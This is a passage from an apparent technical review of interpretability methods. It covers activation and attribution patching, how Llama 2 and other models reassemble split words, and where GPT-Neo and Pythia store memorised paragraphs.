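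The neuron directly raised the probability of common German tokens and indirectly enabled later components that complete typical German three-token sequences. The LessWrong author suggests that neuron 2946 has a similar purpose. "Hot Security" might partly activate neurons that encode "Social Security", and a signal that the pair is novel would let the model ignore that activation. In that case, path patching should show that most of neuron 2946's effect passes through later neurons that encode particular pairs. If most of the effect went directly to the logits, that would mean the neuron mainly promotes certain next tokens.

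A third possibility is that patching neuron 2946 does nothing. The neuron may then be unimportant to the model. Quirke and colleagues counted 229 neurons that distinguished German from English well at some point in training, and removing most of them had no noticeable effect on the model's loss. Neuron 2946 may also have backups, since the author found several similar neurons, so the experimenter should patch these as a group before concluding that the model doesn't use the signal.

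### The cost of a full sweep

Testing the inputs of neuron 2946 takes 12 patches for each pair of phrases, plus two more to separate the parts of head 7. Finding every component that affects the output requires patching each of GPT-2 Small's 12 × 12 = 144 heads and 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons, which takes 37,008 runs at a single position. For 100 pairs of phrases in five sentences, with both noising and denoising, the total is about 37 million runs. That is feasible for a model of this size, but not for a large one.

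Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from calculus. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, starts from the assumption that a patch is a small change, so that the metric responds to it roughly in a straight line:

estimated effect = (donor activation − recipient activation) · gradient

The gradient measures how fast the metric changes with each number in the recipient's activation. One forward run on each input gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all components. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward runs, so the full sweep of GPT-2 Small is equivalent to about four runs instead of 37,008. For the heads of GPT-2 XL on a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold saving.

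The estimate can fail badly where the model is far from linear. In the example, patching head 7's output raises neuron 2946's pre-activation from −0.9 to 2.1, which changes its activation by about +2.2. GPT-2's nonlinearity, GELU, is a smooth version of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, and its slope at −0.9 is about −0.055. The estimate is therefore 3.0 × (−0.055), or about −0.17, which has the wrong sign and misses almost the whole effect. In the noising direction, the true change is −2.2 and the estimate is about −3.2, which is close enough to draw attention to the head. The estimate for the head's output would be exact if the metric were the pre-activation and the rescaling were held fixed.

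Head 7's sharp attention causes a similar problem. Suppose it gives "Social" a weight of 0.99, and a patched key lowers the attention score by 6. If the other scores stay the same, the true weight falls to about 0.20. The softmax is almost flat at 0.99, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.06. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found many such misses among queries and keys in Pythia-12B. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

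They also found that the estimates can miss a component when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, because a small error in either effect can hide it. To reduce these misses, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the nonlinear response of the whole downstream network to a patch. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of that response (r = 0.04), and a correction based on it made the estimates worse. They propose a warning score, the leading error term divided by the size of the estimate. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the GELU example, where the metric is the neuron's own activation, the score is about 8.6. Computing the score takes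 roughly three times as long as a backward pass, and the same calculation supplies a correction. For large changes, they divide the patch into several smaller steps.

In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that attribution patching worked well for the outputs of heads and most layers, but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP layer, which contains neuron 2946. That result comes from replacing the layer's whole output, a much larger change than replacing one neuron, so the estimate for neuron 2946 alone could still be good. A single run with an exact patch would show whether it is. Kramár and colleagues recommend checking the components with the largest estimates this way, then patching random groups of the rest to estimate how large an effect the search could have missed.

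## Split words in Llama 2: pairs that share one token

The patching test has not yet been run on word pairs in GPT-2 Small, but Busigin and Pinter (2026) ran a closely related one on the halves of single words in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took English words that Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, normally reads as one token and gave each word to the model as two. For example, they split "poor" into po|or and "error" into err|or. The model recovers the original word from some splits but not from others. They patched between successful and failed splits to find where the model combines the two halves, a process that Kamoda and colleagues had looked for in GPT-2's weights.

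### Canonicity

Split words are easier to assess than phrases, because the model can also read the same word as a single token. Busigin and Pinter ran the model on both versions, with nothing before the word except a marker that opens the text. The canonicity of a split is the cosine similarity between the two residual streams at the last token, measured at layer 30 of Llama 2's 32 layers:

canonicity(po|or) = cos(stream at "or" after "po", stream at "poor")

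A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Layer normalisation rescales the stream before each component uses it, so the last part of the model then receives almost the same input as it would from the intact word.

The same word can have a good split and a bad one. The split sh|own has a canonicity of 0.96, and the model continues it with "in", "on" and "below", as it does for "shown". The split show|n has a canonicity of 0.29, and the most likely next token is "ights". The model apparently treats the "n" as the beginning of "nights" instead of the end of "shown".

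Across all two-token splits, higher canonicity also went with next-token predictions closer to those for the intact word (a rank correlation of −0.86 with the KL divergence between the two). In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. Busigin and Pinter chose layer 30 because the correlations were strongest there, which slightly inflates these figures, but the correlations peaked at about the same relative depth in all twelve models they tested. The 24% shows that low canonicity doesn't always mean failure. As they acknowledge, a model might represent the word in some other direction that still supports the right predictions.

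### One token changes, the other stays

Each pair combines a successful split with a failed one, and their canonicities differ by at least 0.30. In 6,409 pairs, the two splits share their second token, as in po|or and err|or, which corresponds to comparing "Social Security" with "Hot Security". In another 6,254 pairs, they share their first token, as in fo|lder and fo|od, which corresponds to comparing "Social Security" with "Social Harbor".

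The successful split is the donor and the failed split is the recipient. Busigin and Pinter report the recovered fraction, but they score the patched run by its similarity to the donor's word. After a patch from po|or into err|or, for example, they measure similarity to "poor", not "error". When the pairs shared their second token, this similarity averaged 0.44 in the failed run, 0.91 in the successful run and 0.69 after patching the attention output in layer 1. The recovered fraction is therefore (0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44) = 53%.

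This metric is sensible for tracing how a word's content moves through the model, but less suitable for explaining why one split succeeds and another fails. Two successful splits of different words would also start far apart.

### What layer 1 contributes

When the pairs share their second token, patching the attention output of layer 1 recovers 53% of the difference. When they share their first token, patching the attention output recovers 1%, but patching the output of the layer 1 MLP recovers 52%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention moves information about the first token to the second token's position, where the MLP combines it with the second token.

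Copying the whole residual stream at the second position, at the end of layer 1, recovers 60.5% when the second token is constant. So layer 1's attention output supplies most of what the stream holds about the first token by that point. The whole stream reaches 80% only after layer 2, which means later layers contribute too.

The patches also change the model's predictions. Busigin and Pinter compared the patched run with the intact donor word and used activations from an unrelated word as a control.

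| Patch and measure | Failed split | Unrelated donor | Paired donor | Successful split | Recovered by paired donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, same top prediction | 3.5% | 3.9% | 27.6% | 60.4% | 42% |
| Attention, KL divergence | 3.75 | 3.49 | 1.76 | 0.43 | 60% |
| MLP, same top prediction | 1.9% | 2.9% | 26.8% | 64.0% | 40% |
| MLP, KL divergence | 4.14 | 3.68 | 1.89 | 0.30 | 59% |

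The attention rows use pairs with the same second token, and the MLP rows use pairs with the same first token. The unrelated donor hardly helps in either case, so disturbing the component is not enough to explain the effect.

Three of layer 1's 32 attention heads (24, 27 and 28) carry most of the signal. Head 27 alone recovers 17% of the difference, about a third of what the full attention output recovers. Patching the heads' values accounts for the effect, but patching their attention patterns does not. The heads evidently attend to the first token in both runs but retrieve different information from it. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, head 0.7 is supposed to sharpen its attention pattern when two tokens match.

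The inputs may exaggerate this contrast. A head at the second token can attend only to that token, the one before it and the opening marker, so its attention pattern has few ways to change. In the middle of a sentence, a head might be able to attend to dozens of tokens, and the pattern could matter more.

### A token or a signal of success?

Attention could help rebuild a word by passing the identity of the first token to the second position, or by sending a general signal that the two tokens form a word. The pairs that share a first token are evidence for the first explanation. In each pair, the model rebuilds one split word but not the other, so a general signal should differ between them, but the attention outputs are almost the same.

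| Layer 1 output | Cosine similarity, same first token | Cosine similarity, different first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All heads together | 0.948 | 0.739 |
| Head 24 | 0.923 | 0.214 |
| Head 27 | 0.998 | 0.144 |
| Head 28 | 0.834 | 0.231 |

Head 27 writes almost the same direction after "fo" whether the next token is "lder" or "od", as a carrier does. The patching results are consistent with this, because head 27, like the carrier in the constructed model, had an effect only when the first token changed.

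This is good evidence that the heads carry the first token, but weaker evidence that they carry nothing else, because cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. A head could signal success by writing a longer vector in the same direction. Suppose head 27 gave "fo" a weight of 0.9 before "lder" and 0.3 before "od", with the rest of its attention on a position whose value is close to zero. The two outputs would have a cosine similarity of almost 1, even though one would be three times as long as the other.

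Patching transfers both length and direction, but the 1% result is still inconclusive because the recovered fraction measures similarity to "folder". A signal of success copied from fo|lder into fo|od should help the model rebuild "food", because the recipient's tokens are "fo" and "od". It could not produce "folder", so the recovered fraction would be close to zero even if the signal existed and worked perfectly. Scoring the same patched run against "food" as well would address this.

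The MLP result has a similar problem. The second tokens of fo|lder and fo|od differ, so even an MLP that responded only to the current token would produce different outputs for them, and copying its output from fo|lder might make the recipient more like "folder". The constructed model had the same ambiguity between the detector and the second token's embedding. The control doesn't rule this out, because its unrelated donors had other second tokens. A stricter control would copy the MLP output from a split with the same second token but a different first token, such as shou|lder. If the MLP combines the two tokens, copying from shou|lder should recover much less than copying from fo|lder.

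The timing of the MLP's effect is some evidence for combination. Busigin and Pinter noised each layer's MLP output by copying it from the failed split into the successful one, and measured how long the model continued to depend on the first token's position. In all twelve models, noising the MLP did the most damage while attention was finishing moving information from the first token or just afterwards, never before. If the MLP processed only the current token, there would be no reason for its effect to peak this late.

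### Is this specific to split words?

Early attention also moves information between whole words, so Busigin and Pinter built 1,000 ordinary two-word sequences, paired them and repeated the attention patch. The sequences in each pair shared their second word, as "the cat" and "a cat" do. Because a two-word sequence has no single-token form and therefore no canonicity, Busigin and Pinter scored both kinds of input by similarity to the donor run's residual stream at layer 30. The patch recovered 50.8% of the difference for split words and 6.2% for ordinary sequences.

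The eightfold difference shows that these heads matter much more when the model has to assemble a word, but not that they detect which tokens belong together. "Or" has no space in front of it and " cat" does, so the second token alone often indicates whether it continues a word. A head could respond to whether there is a space without comparing the two tokens.

The control also doesn't test familiar phrases. The model can keep the meanings of "the" and "cat" separate in "the cat", unlike those of "hot" and "dog" in "hot dog". It would be easy to run the same patch on familiar phrases, recombined phrases, and pairs such as "the cat". If familiar phrases scored near 50%, the heads would be part of a mechanism that combines whole words as well as fragments. If they scored near 6%, the results from split words would be a poor guide to phrases such as "Social Security". It would be more interesting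 if familiar phrases scored higher than recombined ones, because the heads would then respond differently when the two words belong together.

### Earlier evidence for two stages

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, had already proposed that attention gathers the parts of a word and MLP layers then supply its meaning. They split single-token words such as "cats" into ca|ts and compared the residual stream at the last piece with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. In Llama 2 7B, the intact word's embedding was the closest in more than 80% of cases at layer 15, and in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words.

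The evidence about attention comes from words that naturally have two tokens. In the first two or three layers, the second token of such a word attended to the first much more than a single-token word attended to the word before it. In later layers it attended to the first token less. This is a correlation, but it fits the finding that the important heads are in layer 1.

The researchers also intervened on the MLPs. In words with common endings, such as eat|ing, they removed the MLP outputs that most resembled the intact word, which came from about 5% of the layers. Recovery of the word fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect. This test is partly circular, because they used the same kind of reading to choose the outputs and to measure the effect of removing them.

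In a second test, which avoids that problem, the researchers split country names in two and asked the model for each country's capital. The model answered 88% correctly. Accuracy fell to 74% when they removed random MLP outputs and to 41% when they removed those that resembled the country's name.

Busigin and Pinter put most of the process in layer 1, while Kaplan and colleagues find the clearest representation of the word around layer 15. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies test different things. Comparing the stream with input embeddings tests whether the word is already explicit. Patching the stream tests whether it holds enough information for the remaining layers to finish forming the word. A stream that contained "po" and "or" side by side, still uncombined, could pass the patching test and fail the embedding comparison. The 80% recovery by layer 2 is therefore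 strong evidence that the first token's information has arrived, but not that the model has finished combining the two tokens.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether later layers use the recovered word in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They gave three models questions in which every character was a separate token. From a chosen layer to the end of the model, they removed the intact word's direction from the residual stream at the positions of that word's characters. Accuracy fell substantially when they began in the early layers but hardly at all when they began late, apparently because the model had already used the word by then.

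Yang and colleagues also blocked attention between characters of the same word. Blocking it in the first five layers made fewer words recoverable in every model. Blocking it from the early layers onwards lowered accuracy much more than blocking it only in the later layers. Both results agree with the account from Llama 2, although they did not identify particular heads or neurons.

The share of original tokens that can be recovered does not explain why some models lose less accuracy than others when given characters as input. On a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B lost only 2.3 percentage points, and at most 53.8% of the original tokens were recoverable in any one layer. Llama 3.2 3B lost 35.8 points, although 69.9% were recoverable. Timing may be part of the explanation, because only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the Llama model's early layers. Within a model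 family, stronger early recovery was associated with smaller losses.

### Longer words and relays

Busigin and Pinter extended the experiment to words of up to six tokens, using pairs that differ only in the first token, such as ant|ic|ipa|tion and part|ic|ipa|tion. They copied the residual stream at the final token from the successful run and recorded the first layer at which this recovered 80% of the difference. It was layer 2 for words of two tokens, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six. A third token therefore delays recovery by about three layers, but the next three together delay it by only one more.

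Distance also matters. In 4,609 three-token pairs that differed only in the middle token, recovery reached 80% at layer 3 instead of layer 5.

These results suggest that the middle tokens relay information about the first token. To test this, Busigin and Pinter noised the residual stream at the middle positions. The middle tokens are the same in both runs, so their streams can differ only in what attention has brought from the first token. Noising one middle position reduced canonicity within a window of two or three layers. The window moved about one layer deeper with each later position, as one would expect if information passed from token to token.

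Noising all the middle positions together in a single layer reduced canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. The joint loss in five-token words was 1.6 times the sum of the losses from single positions, which means that the relays partly replace one another, as in an OR gate. Most of the canonicity survives, so the relays are useful but not essential. The 21% may underestimate their importance because the first token's stream remained intact, so later attention layers could still read from it and restore some of the canonicity.

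For patching phrases of three or more tokens, this means that an experiment at the last token alone would miss part of the mechanism.

### Twelve models and their position encodings

The same two stages appeared in twelve models from eight families, but at different depths. The depth was best predicted by how a model represents token order. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position to the token's embedding. Llama 2 uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

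The table shows seven of the twelve models. The recovered fractions come from copying the whole residual stream at the last token when only the first token differs.

| Model | Position encoding | Recovered by layer 1, two tokens | First layer with 80%, two tokens | First layer with 80%, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | RoPE | 82.8% | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | RoPE | 60.5% | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia 1B | RoPE | 59.9% | 3 | 6 |
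| BLOOM 7B | ALiBi | 51.0% | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 4.0% | 5 | 11 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 15.7% | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 2.3% | 7 | 17 |

All six RoPE models recovered at least half of the difference by layer 1, and none of the five models with learned positions recovered more than about a quarter. Size and training data do not explain this. GPT-J recovered 82.8% and GPT-Neo 4.0%, although both learned from the same text and use the same tokeniser. The tokeniser is harder to rule out, because all five models with learned positions use GPT-2's, and GPT-J is the only RoPE model that does. To test the effect of position encoding properly, one would need to train two models that differ only in that respect.

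Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative positions can pick out the previous token immediately, while a model with learned positions must first compute which token is adjacent. They present this as an untested hypothesis, and the weights of GPT-2 Small count somewhat against it. Kamoda and colleagues found two position effects in that model's first attention layer, one that rises steadily towards the current token and one that rises and falls like a wave. Together they concentrate the attention of heads such as head 7 on the nearest tokens, without any computation in an earlier layer. But favouring the last few tokens is not the same as selecting the previous one, so the hypothesis could still be right.

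These figures are also a reason for caution about the account of head 0.7 and neuron 2946. In GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, almost none of the information needed to rebuild a split word has reached the last token by layer 1. The twelve models did not include GPT-2 Small, and a simple signal of familiarity may require less than rebuilding a word. Still, an experimenter patching word pairs in GPT-2 should search well beyond the first layer.

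All of this evidence comes from English words. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that the effect of unusual splits varies widely between languages, models and tasks, so the depths in the table may not hold elsewhere.

### Why success is not familiarity

Both po|or and err|or are novel pairs by the usual measure of exposure, although both spell common English words. Llama 2 uses byte-pair encoding, and *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains that such a tokeniser always splits the same text into the same tokens. A model that sees "poor" as one token during training has therefore not learned from po|or as a spelling of that word. Success and failure must depend on something other than familiarity, such as how strongly the last token suggests the start of a different word. "N" can begin thousands of words, which may be why show|n fails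 and sh|own succeeds.

Busigin and Pinter also found that the early residual stream predicts success. They took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction. At layer 2 of Llama 2, this direction separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. They kept splits of the same word together when dividing the data for testing, but splits of different words can still share a last token, so a probe could learn that a final "n" usually means failure. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score rises over the first layers, while the identity of the last token is available from the start. The result is still a correlation, and since every split spells a real word, the direction only marks whether the model assembled that word successfully.

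Another experiment by Kaplan and colleagues comes closer to comparing familiar and novel combinations. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2 naturally splits into two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens among them, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. This is almost the same as recombining familiar pairs. A simple classifier that compared each activation with its nearest neighbours separated words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at layer 13, but did little better than chance in the first few layers.

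They then tried the classifier one token before the end, using words of at least three tokens, and its accuracy was only 61%. They take this as evidence that the model responds to complete words and not just to tokens that often occur together. If they are right, a mechanism that recognises words may not respond to every familiar pair, because the first two tokens of a longer word can be a common sequence without being a unit. The experimenters did not patch between words and nonwords, so these results don't show whether the model uses the distinction.

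The model also seems to treat natural two-word names as units. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read the current token and its neighbours from the residual stream of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the end of a name such as "Star Wars", or of a word with several tokens, the probes' accuracy in identifying these tokens fell quickly in the early layers, which did not happen at other tokens. They suggest that a representation of the whole name replaces the separate tokens.

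They turned this loss into a score for any sequence of tokens. Let δ(t, s) be the probability that a probe at position t assigns to the correct token s in layer 1, minus the same probability in layer 9. For a pair with first token A and second token B, preceded by the tokens Y and Z in that order, the score is

[δ(B, B) + δ(B, A) − δ(B, Z) − δ(A, Z) − δ(A, Y)] / 5

The score is high if the model loses information about A and B at the end of the pair but keeps information about the tokens before the pair. On Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences the score selected for Llama 2 were multi-token words or names, but it found fewer than 2% of all such words. For Llama 3, only 5% of the selected sequences were multi-token words or names.

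Feucht and colleagues tested only names the model knew, and note that invented towns and people who aren't famous remain an open question. If "Star Court" loses its token information as quickly as "Star Wars" does, the loss reflects combining two words in general. If "Star Court" keeps that information, the score could serve as an internal metric for patching between familiar and novel pairs.

The tokens from Busigin and Pinter's examples would allow a direct test of familiarity in split words. Exchanging the second tokens of po|or and fo|od gives po|od and fo|or, neither of which is an English word. Canonicity is undefined for these two, so the test would need a metric that does not require an intact word, such as a linear version of the probe for words and nonwords. An experimenter could compute the interaction contrast for the layer 1 MLP on all four inputs, then copy the MLP's output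 from an unrelated real word into fo|or. If this moved the probe's reading towards "word", the MLP's output would carry a general signal that two tokens belong together. If only donors that shared a token with the recipient had an effect, the output would carry information about particular words.

Words that the tokeniser splits by itself would be even closer to "Social Security", because their tokens appeared together in the model's training data. These words have no single-token form to use as a reference, and Busigin and Pinter leave open whether the same mechanism handles them.

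## Memorised and altered paragraphs in GPT-Neo 125M

Language models can also recite some passages of their training text that are much longer than a word or a phrase. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied this in GPT-Neo 125M, a small 12-layer model trained on the Pile. They altered one token in a memorised passage so that the model stopped reciting it, then patched between the intact and altered versions. The design resembles changing "Social Security" to "Hot Security", but the familiar unit is a whole paragraph.

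### Which paragraphs count as memorised

A paragraph in this study is any sequence of 100 tokens. The model received the first 50 (the prefix) and generated the next 50, always choosing the most probable token. The exact match score is the number of generated tokens that agree with the original before the first mismatch. Of 13,450 paragraphs, 442 had the maximum score of 50, and Stoehr and colleagues labelled these memorised. They labelled the 12,422 paragraphs with scores of 10 or less non-memorised and put the remaining 586 in neither group.

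All of these paragraphs come from the training data, so the second group is not novel in the way that "Hot Security" is. The labels separate text the model can reproduce from text it can't, and a paragraph in the second group might still be familiar to it.

Exact match is also a fragile criterion. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) retested sequences from a public list of those supposedly memorised by Pythia models, and 10 to 20% failed the exact-match test. Most of the generated tokens were still correct, and the failures were likely caused by small numerical differences in hardware and software.

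### Altering one token

Stoehr and colleagues replaced each token of a prefix in turn with a random token from the vocabulary and had the model generate again. In one paragraph, replacing "email" lowered the exact match score by 45, although the word was about 20 tokens before the generated text. A few distinctive tokens often had effects of this size. On average, though, replacing a token damaged memorised paragraphs less than non-memorised ones.

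The score can overstate the damage. One prefix comes from a newsletter sign-up page, and its original continuation begins with "three actions in your inbox every week". After the alteration, the model wrote "03" instead of "three actions" and then went back to the original text. This continuation scores 0, although the model lost very little of the paragraph.

### Patching at the altered position

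For the patching experiment, Stoehr and colleagues took 50 memorised paragraphs and chose the position in each prefix where an alteration changed the continuation most. They then found the first generated token that differed between the two versions. This is a sensible place to measure because the two runs contain the same text up to that point, apart from the altered token. After that, each run continues from its own output, so later differences have several causes.

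They copied activations at the altered position from the memorised run into the altered run (denoising) and in the opposite direction (noising). The metric was the change in loss at the first affected token. For example, using invented numbers, if the memorised token has a probability of 0.90 in the memorised run, 0.05 in the altered run and 0.50 after denoising one component, the losses (negative natural logarithms) are 0.11, 3.00 and 0.69. Denoising that component recovers (0.69 − 3.00) / (0.11 − 3.00), or 80%, of the difference in loss between the two runs.

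Patching only at the altered position limits what the experiment can find. The inputs differ only in the altered token, so copying its embedding alone would restore the memorised run completely. Early components at that position can therefore have large effects just because they carry the token's identity. In later layers, the effects should shrink as attention finishes moving the token's information to other positions. The experiment shows where information leaves the altered token, but the model may combine it with the rest of the paragraph elsewhere. Patching at the last position before the first affected token would be a better way to look for that step.

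### The gradient map and head 1.2

Most of the paper relies on gradients instead. Stoehr and colleagues computed how strongly the loss on the 50 continuation tokens responds to each weight and kept the largest absolute value in each component. Non-memorised paragraphs had larger gradients overall, but memorised paragraphs had a larger share of their gradient in the lower layers. A second map used an objective that raises the loss on a memorised paragraph while keeping predictions on non-memorised ones unchanged. In both maps, the value matrix of head 1.2 (layer 1, head 2) stood out most.

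The paper is inconsistent about whether patching agrees with these maps. Its related work section says that patching points to other components, but its limitations section says that the different methods point to similar ones. There is good reason to expect some disagreement, because the gradient of a weight adds up its influence at every position, whereas the patches changed only one. If head 1.2 moves information from "email" to a later position, copying its output at "email" would miss this, but copying its value vector there would not. The gradients also depended on what was measured. When Stoehr and colleagues computed them for activations at the altered token, the large values were in the keys and queries of layer 2.

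They also tested the gradient map by fine-tuning only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. Ten steps made the model forget memorised paragraphs more thoroughly than training all the weights did, with less damage to other text. Training a random 0.1% did not work. This shows that the selected weights affect recitation, but Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that the forgetting was often superficial. They tried about 1,000 variants of each prompt, changing the cut-off point or replacing a word with a similar one. After this kind of fine-tuning, the model could still recite 22% of sequences in full with the original prompt and 56% with the best variant.

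Head 1.2 attends mainly to rare tokens. From the first generated position, it attends to words such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email" rather than to punctuation. Stoehr and colleagues ranked the tokens in each paragraph by corpus frequency and added up the attention each rank received. For head 1.2, attention and frequency had a correlation of −0.97. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model might use a paragraph's rare words as a signature for looking up the rest.

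This behaviour fits a carrier better than a detector. The correlation covers all the paragraphs in the corpus, and the model had memorised only about 3% of them, so the head evidently favours rare tokens whether or not they appear in a memorised combination. Head 0.7 in GPT-2 Small has a similar bias. To test whether head 1.2 also responds to the combination, one could exchange a rare word between two memorised paragraphs and compute the interaction contrast.

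An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that a model can memorise a text without its attention heads learning anything about that text. They froze all the attention weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and continued training it on data that included new texts. When a text appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model still memorised about 40 tokens on average, roughly 80% as many as with all weights trainable. When a text appeared once in every 50,000 examples, the model did not memorise it. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox (2026)*, a study of memorisation shortcuts in Qwen models, patching MLPs also recovered more accuracy than patching attention heads.

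Recitation in larger models is also unlikely to depend on one head. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads that the model didn't need for ordinary text. This reduced the number of sequences it could recite by 91.5%. Removing a different set of heads, chosen with another benchmark, also caused a large drop.

### Familiarity or a retrieval cue

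Replacing "email" could stop the recitation because the model no longer recognises the text as familiar, or because it lacks a cue needed to retrieve this particular continuation.

Another toy model shows why loss on the memorised continuation can't separate the two. Let g be 1 if the model detects familiar text, and let k be 1 if it has the cue for paragraph P. The metric is 6gk, the advantage of P's memorised token over its main competitor, so a higher metric means a lower loss. Q is another memorised paragraph with its own cue.

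| What the alteration removes | Metric in the altered run | After patching that component from intact P | After patching it from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The familiarity signal g | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| The cue k | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The two rows show the same results for the alteration and for the patch from the intact paragraph. Only patching from Q distinguishes the rows, as patching from the other familiar pair did in the first constructed model. The experimenter should also record the probability of Q's next token, because patching in a component that carries content should raise it. If the alteration removes both g and k, patching either one alone does nothing, so the test would have to restore k from P and take g from Q.

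Q's activations should come from the same position in its prefix as the one being patched in P's, since GPT-Neo uses learned position vectors. Another donor could be a text the model has seen often but can't recite. Eichin and colleagues used such sequences, which occurred more than five times in the training data, as controls. If a patch from one of them helped the model recite P, the patched component would carry a sign of exposure that doesn't depend on successful recall.

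A patch that restores a familiarity signal can even increase the loss, which makes the patch look harmful. Suppose familiarity makes the model more confident by multiplying every logit. At the first affected token, the altered run prefers some other token, so the memorised one might have a logit of 4 and its competitor 5. With only these two tokens, the loss on the memorised one is ln(1 + e) = 1.31. Doubling both logits raises the loss to ln(1 + e²) = 2.13.

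The margin between the two highest logits avoids this problem because it does not depend on one chosen continuation. In the example, it rises from 1 to 2. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found average margins of 8.79 on memorised text and 2.01 on non-memorised text in Pythia-2.8B, and 7.68 and 2.02 in GPT-2 XL. However, the margin can also be large on text that is merely predictable, such as the next number in a list. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not match the two groups for predictability, so the margin would need that control before it could measure familiarity.

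Examples from Pythia 6.9B suggest that the cue may not be a single token. Huang and colleagues altered the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, which introduces Mr and Mrs Dursley of number four, Privet Drive. The model still finished the sentence from memory when the address became Oak Street. It also did so for "Mr and Mrs Weasley, residing at four Privet Drive", but not for "Mr and Mrs Weasley, of number four, Privet Drive", which is closer to the original. These are selected examples, but they show that the number of altered tokens doesn't determine whether the model recalls the sentence.

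### Starting and continuing a recitation

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, asked whether the same components of GPT-Neo 125M both start a recitation and keep it going. They shortened the contexts of 4,047 memorised Wikipedia passages until the model no longer followed the original text. They then used attribution patching to score the edges between components.

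To study continuation, Lasy and colleagues took a shortened context and added either the memorised next token or the token the model preferred. One context ends with "is a Polish weightlifter". The memorised text continues with a full stop and then "He", while the model prefers "who" to the full stop. A circuit of only 14 edges, 0.04% of the total, reproduced almost the whole effect on the next memorised token. They were sceptical of such a small circuit, and the example shows one possible explanation, which is that "He" is natural after a full stop and almost impossible after "who", whether or not the model has memorised the passage.

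To study how a recitation starts, they paired each shortened context with a similar, non-memorised one after which the model predicted the memorised token. In one pair, a memorised sentence about a South Korean fencer continues with a full stop, but the model prefers "who". After a similar sentence about a South Korean sprinter, it prefers the full stop. Patching from the second sentence into the first can make the model choose the memorised token. But because the second sentence is not memorised, a successful patch shows how the model promotes a full stop, not how it recognises familiar text.

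The 141-edge circuit for starting also worked on the continuation task. Noising it lowered accuracy on the memorised token from 97% to 13%, about as much as noising the whole model. The circuits for continuing transferred less well, and even one with 141 edges scored only 0.73 on the starting task, where 1 is perfect. Lasy and colleagues conclude that starting involves something that continuing does not. Given how they built the pairs, the difference could also come from how the model predicts punctuation and common words. They recommend checking the circuits with exact patches but did not do this themselves.

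Lasy and colleagues also found it easier to stop a recitation than to induce one, and contrasted this with the earlier finding that memorised paragraphs are hard to alter. The two results are compatible because Stoehr and colleagues altered one token in a full 50-token prefix, while Lasy and colleagues had shortened the context until the recitation depended on a single token.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

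The patching experiments on GPT-Neo compare two different inputs, which always differ in more than familiarity. Huang and colleagues avoided this by training two copies of the same Pythia checkpoint on almost identical data. Only one copy saw a set of new texts, which the researchers had checked for overlap with the Pile. They then gave both copies the same prompt and patched activations from the copy that had memorised the text into the one that had never seen it.

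Huang and colleagues excluded the memorised tokens that the second copy predicted without patching, about a quarter of the total. For the rest, copying the last layer's residual stream produced the next memorised token 85% of the time. Patching a single layer almost never produced four memorised tokens in a row. They interpret this as a sign that the memory is spread across tokens. For the last layer, this result also follows from the architecture, because later positions don't receive that layer's output.

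They also measured how much of the work the second copy's own weights could do. In one patch, they replaced only the input to an MLP and let the second copy compute the output. In another, they replaced the output as well. With success rates p measured against a baseline in which the MLP kept its original input, the share is

(p with input replaced − p baseline) / (p with output replaced − p baseline)

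For invented success rates of 40%, 60% and 10%, in that order, this gives 30 / 50 = 60%. The actual share was above 50% for most MLP and attention layers, so weights that had never learned the text could do much of the computation. The share was about 30% for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4. These components are the most likely to hold information specific to the text, which agrees with the gradient map from GPT-Neo.

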